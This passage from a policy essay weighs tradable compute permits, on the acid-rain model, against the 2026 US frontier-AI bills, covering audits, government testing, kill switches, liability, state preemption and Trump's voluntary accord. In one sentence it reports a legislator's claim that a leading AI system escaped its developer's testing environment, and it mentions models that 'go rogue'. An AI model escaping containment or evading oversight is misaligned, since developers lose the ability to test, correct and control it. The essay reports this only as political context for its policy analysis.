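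Larsen and colleagues raise a related problem with perplexity limits. Companies could keep developing better algorithms without using them in a new model. If someone stole those algorithms, or the companies later abandoned the limits, capabilities could jump quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal, because a delay is valuable and the jump might never happen. But they would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well, which would be much harder to meter than compute or sulfur.

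### Risk weights, moving caps and other rules

Christoph's risk multiplier is meant to address several of these problems. In the earlier example, each permit gave developer A nearly twice as much compute as developer B, whose safeguards were weaker. If their algorithms were equally efficient, A could outbid B, and trading would favor the safer company. But if B's were twice as efficient, B would get slightly more effective training from each permit and could outbid A again.

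The multiplier could account for efficiency, but its average would have to rise sixfold every year to offset a sixfold yearly improvement. The multiplier would also depend on evaluations of each model. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, wrote in a request for proposals that capability evaluations "are not on track for the role they are expected to play". Compute is easy to count, but this would matter less the more a permit's value depended on the multiplier.

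A cap could instead tighten by a rule written into the law, which would avoid the problem the EPA had with a sulfur cap it could not change. Bornstein and Bedi give a simple formula that a regulator could use:

Allowances = *γ* × *H*

*H* is a company's past emissions, or here its past compute, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. With *γ* at one-sixth and *H* set each year to the previous year's allowances, the cap would keep up with Ho and colleagues' estimate. A better rule would update *γ* as new measurements came in. Perplexity might be more useful for this than as a limit, because a regulator could check how much compute developers need to reach a given loss and adjust the cap. This would still leave out progress in reinforcement learning.

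Even a perfectly adjusted cap would become harder to enforce. A run that needs 36,000 chips today would need 6,000 in a year and 1,000 in two. Many more organizations could afford it, and the regulator would have to watch far more data centers. backslashN worries that unmonitored computers may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they aren't already. Kaplan's company draws a less sweeping conclusion from its own low figures. IT之家 reports that McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation for AI research, but wants regulators to look at models' capabilities and at how quickly AI is speeding up research.

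Christoph's most modest reply is that permits would be only one part of regulation, alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. On that view, compute does not have to measure danger exactly. A rough cap could slow the largest training runs while other rules covered individual models, and auction revenue could pay for auditors. This is a reasonable case for limiting compute, but a weaker one for copying the Acid Rain Program. The EPA could let utilities choose their own methods because fewer tons of sulfur dioxide meant less acid rain, whereas an AI regulator would still have to inspect how each developer made its models safe.

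## 2025 and 2026: what the parties accept and reject in AI remedies

Members of Congress who want to regulate frontier AI have proposed audits, government tests, emergency powers and liability in 2026. None of the main proposals appears to include tradable permits, so the debate in Congress doesn't directly show whether a permit market would attract Republicans, but it does show which other remedies have.

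### The proposals by instrument

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a long draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced its rules for frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. Trahan has since revised that bill without Obernolte. In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.

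The table sorts these proposals by instrument and adds a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. For FRONTIER, it lists the sponsors of the July version.

| Instrument | Proposals | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | MONITOR | Schiff | None |
| Testing by the government | SAFE | Jacobs, Beyer | Maloy |
| Outside audits | Great American draft, FRONTIER, MONITOR | Trahan, Peters, Subramanyan, Schiff | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin |
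| Published safety plans and incident reports | Great American draft, FRONTIER, SAFE | Trahan, Peters, Subramanyan, Jacobs, Beyer | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin, Maloy |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | FRONTIER, SAFE, MONITOR | Trahan, Peters, Subramanyan, Jacobs, Beyer, Schiff | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin, Maloy |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions | SAFE | Jacobs, Beyer | Maloy |
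| A working way to shut models down | AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu | Moran |
| Tradable permits | None | None | None |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three newest bills. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. The revised FRONTIER Act leaves the testing to private auditors and sets no binding federal safety standards. SAFE is the strongest of the three and currently the only one with a Republican sponsor, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

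SAFE also comes closest to a cap. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing center impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Compute is one of those inputs, so the center could limit how much compute each company used. A company that stayed under its limit could not sell the unused portion.

The July version of FRONTIER has the most detailed procedure for stopping a model. Its rules depend on a company's size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also need a licensed auditor to assess its precautions continuously. In an emergency, the bill would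 work like this:

1. An auditor who finds an imminent risk of catastrophe refers it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding.
3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

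The bill covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would let the official in charge raise that threshold, but apparently not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a growing number of capable models would fall below the threshold unless Congress amended the bill. The EPA had the same problem with the sulfur cap, which only Congress could tighten.

### Objections to the bills

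The fiercest dispute has been over state laws. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Obernolte supported a moratorium in summer 2025 that would have replaced most state AI laws "with essentially nothing". That attempt failed. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again in November. Obernolte then spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan agreed to be that partner after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense.

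Their June draft offered Democrats federal audits and disclosure rules, but in return it would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

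Bullock, who studies AI law, considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought Congress should reject it because it overrode too many state laws. Bullock expected most AI safety advocates to support the draft or stay neutral if it overrode only the state rules it duplicated.

The sponsors moved in that direction. The July bill targeted state rules on catastrophic risk, such as those in California, New York and Illinois, and left most other state AI laws alone. By December, none of the three main bills would have overridden stronger state laws. Trahan's proposals kept audits and disclosure throughout, so the treatment of the states changed much more than the choice of policy instrument.

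The dispute over state laws sometimes crosses party lines. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the July bill for avoiding "a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Maloy, a Republican, said she likes the SAFE AI Act partly because it "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

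#### Who should test the models

Senators have argued more directly about which policy instrument to use. In September, Republican leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

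*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a safety bill the following week. A month later, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described Thune and Klobuchar as still far from a deal. Neither public nor private testing puts a price on harm, so even this argument was mostly about which kind of inspection to use.

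#### Cost and red tape

Republican sponsors have worried about the burden on smaller companies. Scott Franklin of Florida supported FRONTIER because it covered only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and spared others "unnecessary federal red tape". Exempting small firms is a simple way to address that concern, and it adds little risk as long as only rich companies can train dangerous models.

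Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down, make a similar appeal to growth. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lieu, Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, compared such controls to the brakes that let a driver go fast. Brett Guthrie, a Republican, has also supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". He chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as John Dingell did when he blocked acid rain bills.

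### President Trump and AI regulation

President Trump has at different times questioned the danger of AI, worried about China and objected to regulation itself. On September 14, 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. By the end of the month, he and six AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

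Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. It soon told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

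Trump's change in tone looks a little like solution aversion in reverse, since he spoke more seriously about risk once he had a voluntary remedy to offer. But he may not have changed his mind about the danger. He could think the risk of human extinction is a hoax and still worry about AI's other "bad elements". Public opinion before the November elections could also explain the change.

The Trump administration had already gone well beyond voluntary measures. On June 12 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock calls this "a de facto licensing regime", set up without due process for the company. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR, a Democrat's bill, would in effect write the administration's current approach into law.

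In December the task force and the companies set deadlines for the voluntary agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Standards for internal controls and board reviews are due in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the agreement is nonbinding, so missing a deadline would not be illegal.

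### What voters have said

Majorities of both parties think AI is developing too fast, according to a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Among all American adults, 64 percent held that view and 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. Hashim and colleagues describe a poll by their own publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown.

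These answers suggest that a Republican in Congress could support some limits without offending most Republican voters. They do not show which limits those voters would like, since people who want a slowdown might still dislike a government license or a permit market. Polls on climate policy have also been a poor guide to how members of Congress vote.

No one seems to have published an AI version of Campbell and Kay's experiment on solution aversion. Such a study could directly compare audits, licenses, liability and tradable permits, but it would need a much larger sample than the original. Estimating the difference between two remedies to within about 5 percentage points would take nearly 800 people from each party for each remedy, or more than 6,000 people for all four.

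### The political conditions of 1990 and 2026

In January 2027, Democrats will take control of Congress under a Republican president, the same division of power under which the 1990 law passed. Most of the other conditions that helped emissions trading in 1990 are weaker for AI or missing.

#### An agreed target

By the summer of 1989, President Bush and the environmental groups both supported cutting SO2 by 10 million tons, and the debate turned to how to do it. The AI bills set no comparable target for reducing risk. The July version of FRONTIER defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain dangerous uses or behavior. An auditor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

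Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits but could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, the expected damage would be $1 billion and the model would pass. If the chance were 1 in 50, the expected damage would be $20 billion and it would fail. Auditors would have to tell these cases apart for a kind of disaster that has never happened. Despite its apparent precision, the test postpones the disagreement over how much risk to accept until the audit.

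Politicians chose 10 million tons partly because it was a round number, so they could also choose a somewhat arbitrary limit for AI. They would still need to count something that stayed closely tied to the danger.

#### An endorser from the other side

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) reassured environmentalists about a Republican president's plan. Similarly, Obernolte, Maloy and the Kill Switch Act's Republican sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, give Democratic ideas some protection from criticism on the right. But Bullock pointed out in the summer that Obernolte and Trahan were fairly junior and seemed to lack the support of their parties' leaders. Thune's talks with Klobuchar matter more in that respect, even without a deal.

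AI companies are awkward endorsers of regulation because they have an interest in weak rules, whereas EDF was useful to Bush because it did not own any power plants. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) was glad that the largest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework in June, which Khan (2026) examined in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. But when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that the bill might make dangerous models legally harder to stop.

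#### Losers who can be compensated

Congress gave utilities allowances worth billions of dollars a year. The AI bills have no allowances to give, so they offer companies other benefits, the most valuable of which may be a single national standard in place of many state ones. Congress can also grant this benefit in part, by overriding fewer state laws or overriding them for fewer years, as Obernolte and Trahan did. But a national standard has clear opponents in the states that want to keep their own laws, while an extra allowance under the ratchet had none.

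Due process is easier to grant. FRONTIER's emergency procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophe. A company that had watched the government force Fable 5 off the market might welcome fixed deadlines and a hearing, even as part of a stricter law. Utilities in 1990 did not face that kind of improvised control.

The June draft also ordered a study of aid for workers displaced by AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. It would draw on the program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, the same model Mitchell and Dole used in their alternative to Byrd's plan for coal miners. Unlike the miners, who would lose their jobs because of the acid rain law, these workers would be displaced by AI itself. Helping them might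 attract votes, but it would not compensate the companies that the law restricts.

#### Defenders of an existing system

In 1990 there was no federal acid rain program for old power plants, so few people had one to defend. There is no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI either, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own, and supporters of those laws have fought to keep them. Bullock gives another reason the state laws may be hard to replace. A federal bill would add expertise and the power to write detailed rules, but the Commerce Department might not use that power well, because its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been skeptical about AI safety. A state that gave up its law could end up with a federal rule that nobody enforced.

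#### A calm debate

Acid rain had been a familiar issue for a decade, and no emergency forced Congress to act. The AI debate is much less calm. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in July that a leading AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyan, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". In early December, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive at hearings on whether a customer had diverted the company's chips to China.

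This urgency helps explain why legislators have written bills so quickly. It probably also favors remedies that are easy to understand, such as a kill switch or the power to block a release. A permit market would take a regulator years to design, monitor and adjust, and it may not reassure a voter who has just heard about an escaped model.

Urgency has not yet led to floor votes. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

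### Markets, audits, liability and politics

A supporter of tradable permits could respond to Trump's rejection of "robust regulation" by pointing out that trading helped the first President Bush reconcile a new environmental law with his party's views and accept a larger cut in emissions. If Congress gave the Commerce Department power to limit compute, as SAFE would, letting companies trade compute permits might reduce the cost of compliance and make a stricter limit acceptable.

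At least five House Republicans have sponsored conventional AI rules, while no member of either party seems to have sponsored a permit market. Trading also makes sense only with a cap, which is the part most likely to alarm people who fear losing to China on AI. Opponents of the carbon bills found it easy to attack the cap and call the market a tax.

There is much better evidence that both parties support audits. Audits appear in the June draft, in FRONTIER, which has three Republican sponsors, and in Trump's agreement with six companies. They do not require agreement on a national limit. A company can also present an audit to customers as a sign of quality, which is harder with a license that every competitor must have.

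The parties both support audits, but they don't mean quite the same thing by the word. Trump's audits are voluntary, while FRONTIER would fine a very large developer up to $1 million a day for violating its auditing rules. Bullock warns that when AI companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will compete to cause the least trouble. Federal licensing could limit this, and FRONTIER would also require Congress's auditing office to report each year on whether the auditors were independent. Bullock also found that the June draft did not make clear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's precautions inadequate. The July bill added emergency orders, but those apply only when a catastrophe is imminent, so an audit that finds a serious but slower danger might lead only to a critical report.

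Liability would give companies a reason to prevent harms that no auditor had thought of. SAFE would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, which seems moderate, since most businesses are already liable for some of the damage they cause. The government also wouldn't have to choose a safety method. But only one Republican has publicly backed this provision, as part of a larger bill, and a company still can't pay damages greater than its own worth. The June draft, by contrast, would have prevented people from suing auditors over losses from a model they had audited.

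Events in 2026 also lend some support to the view that the choice of instrument matters little. Democrats rejected the June draft mainly because it limited state law. Trahan's new bill kept the audits and dropped most of those limits, but she lost her Republican cosponsor, Obernolte. The two are still talking, and his reasons for staying off the new bill are not public. Trump's tone changed within weeks without any new kind of remedy. New leaders explain the passage of the acid rain law better than emissions trading does, and the change of control in Congress may likewise matter more for AI than the choice between audits and permits.

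That view works better for predicting whether Congress will pass a law than for judging what the law will do. Under the voluntary agreement, a company chooses its own auditor and can legally ignore the auditor's advice. Under SAFE, a government evaluator could test the model before the company's own engineers used it, and the Secretary of Commerce could stop its release. A Republican who has accepted the voluntary agreement may still oppose SAFE, and most of the stated opposition to "robust regulation" concerns the difference between the two.
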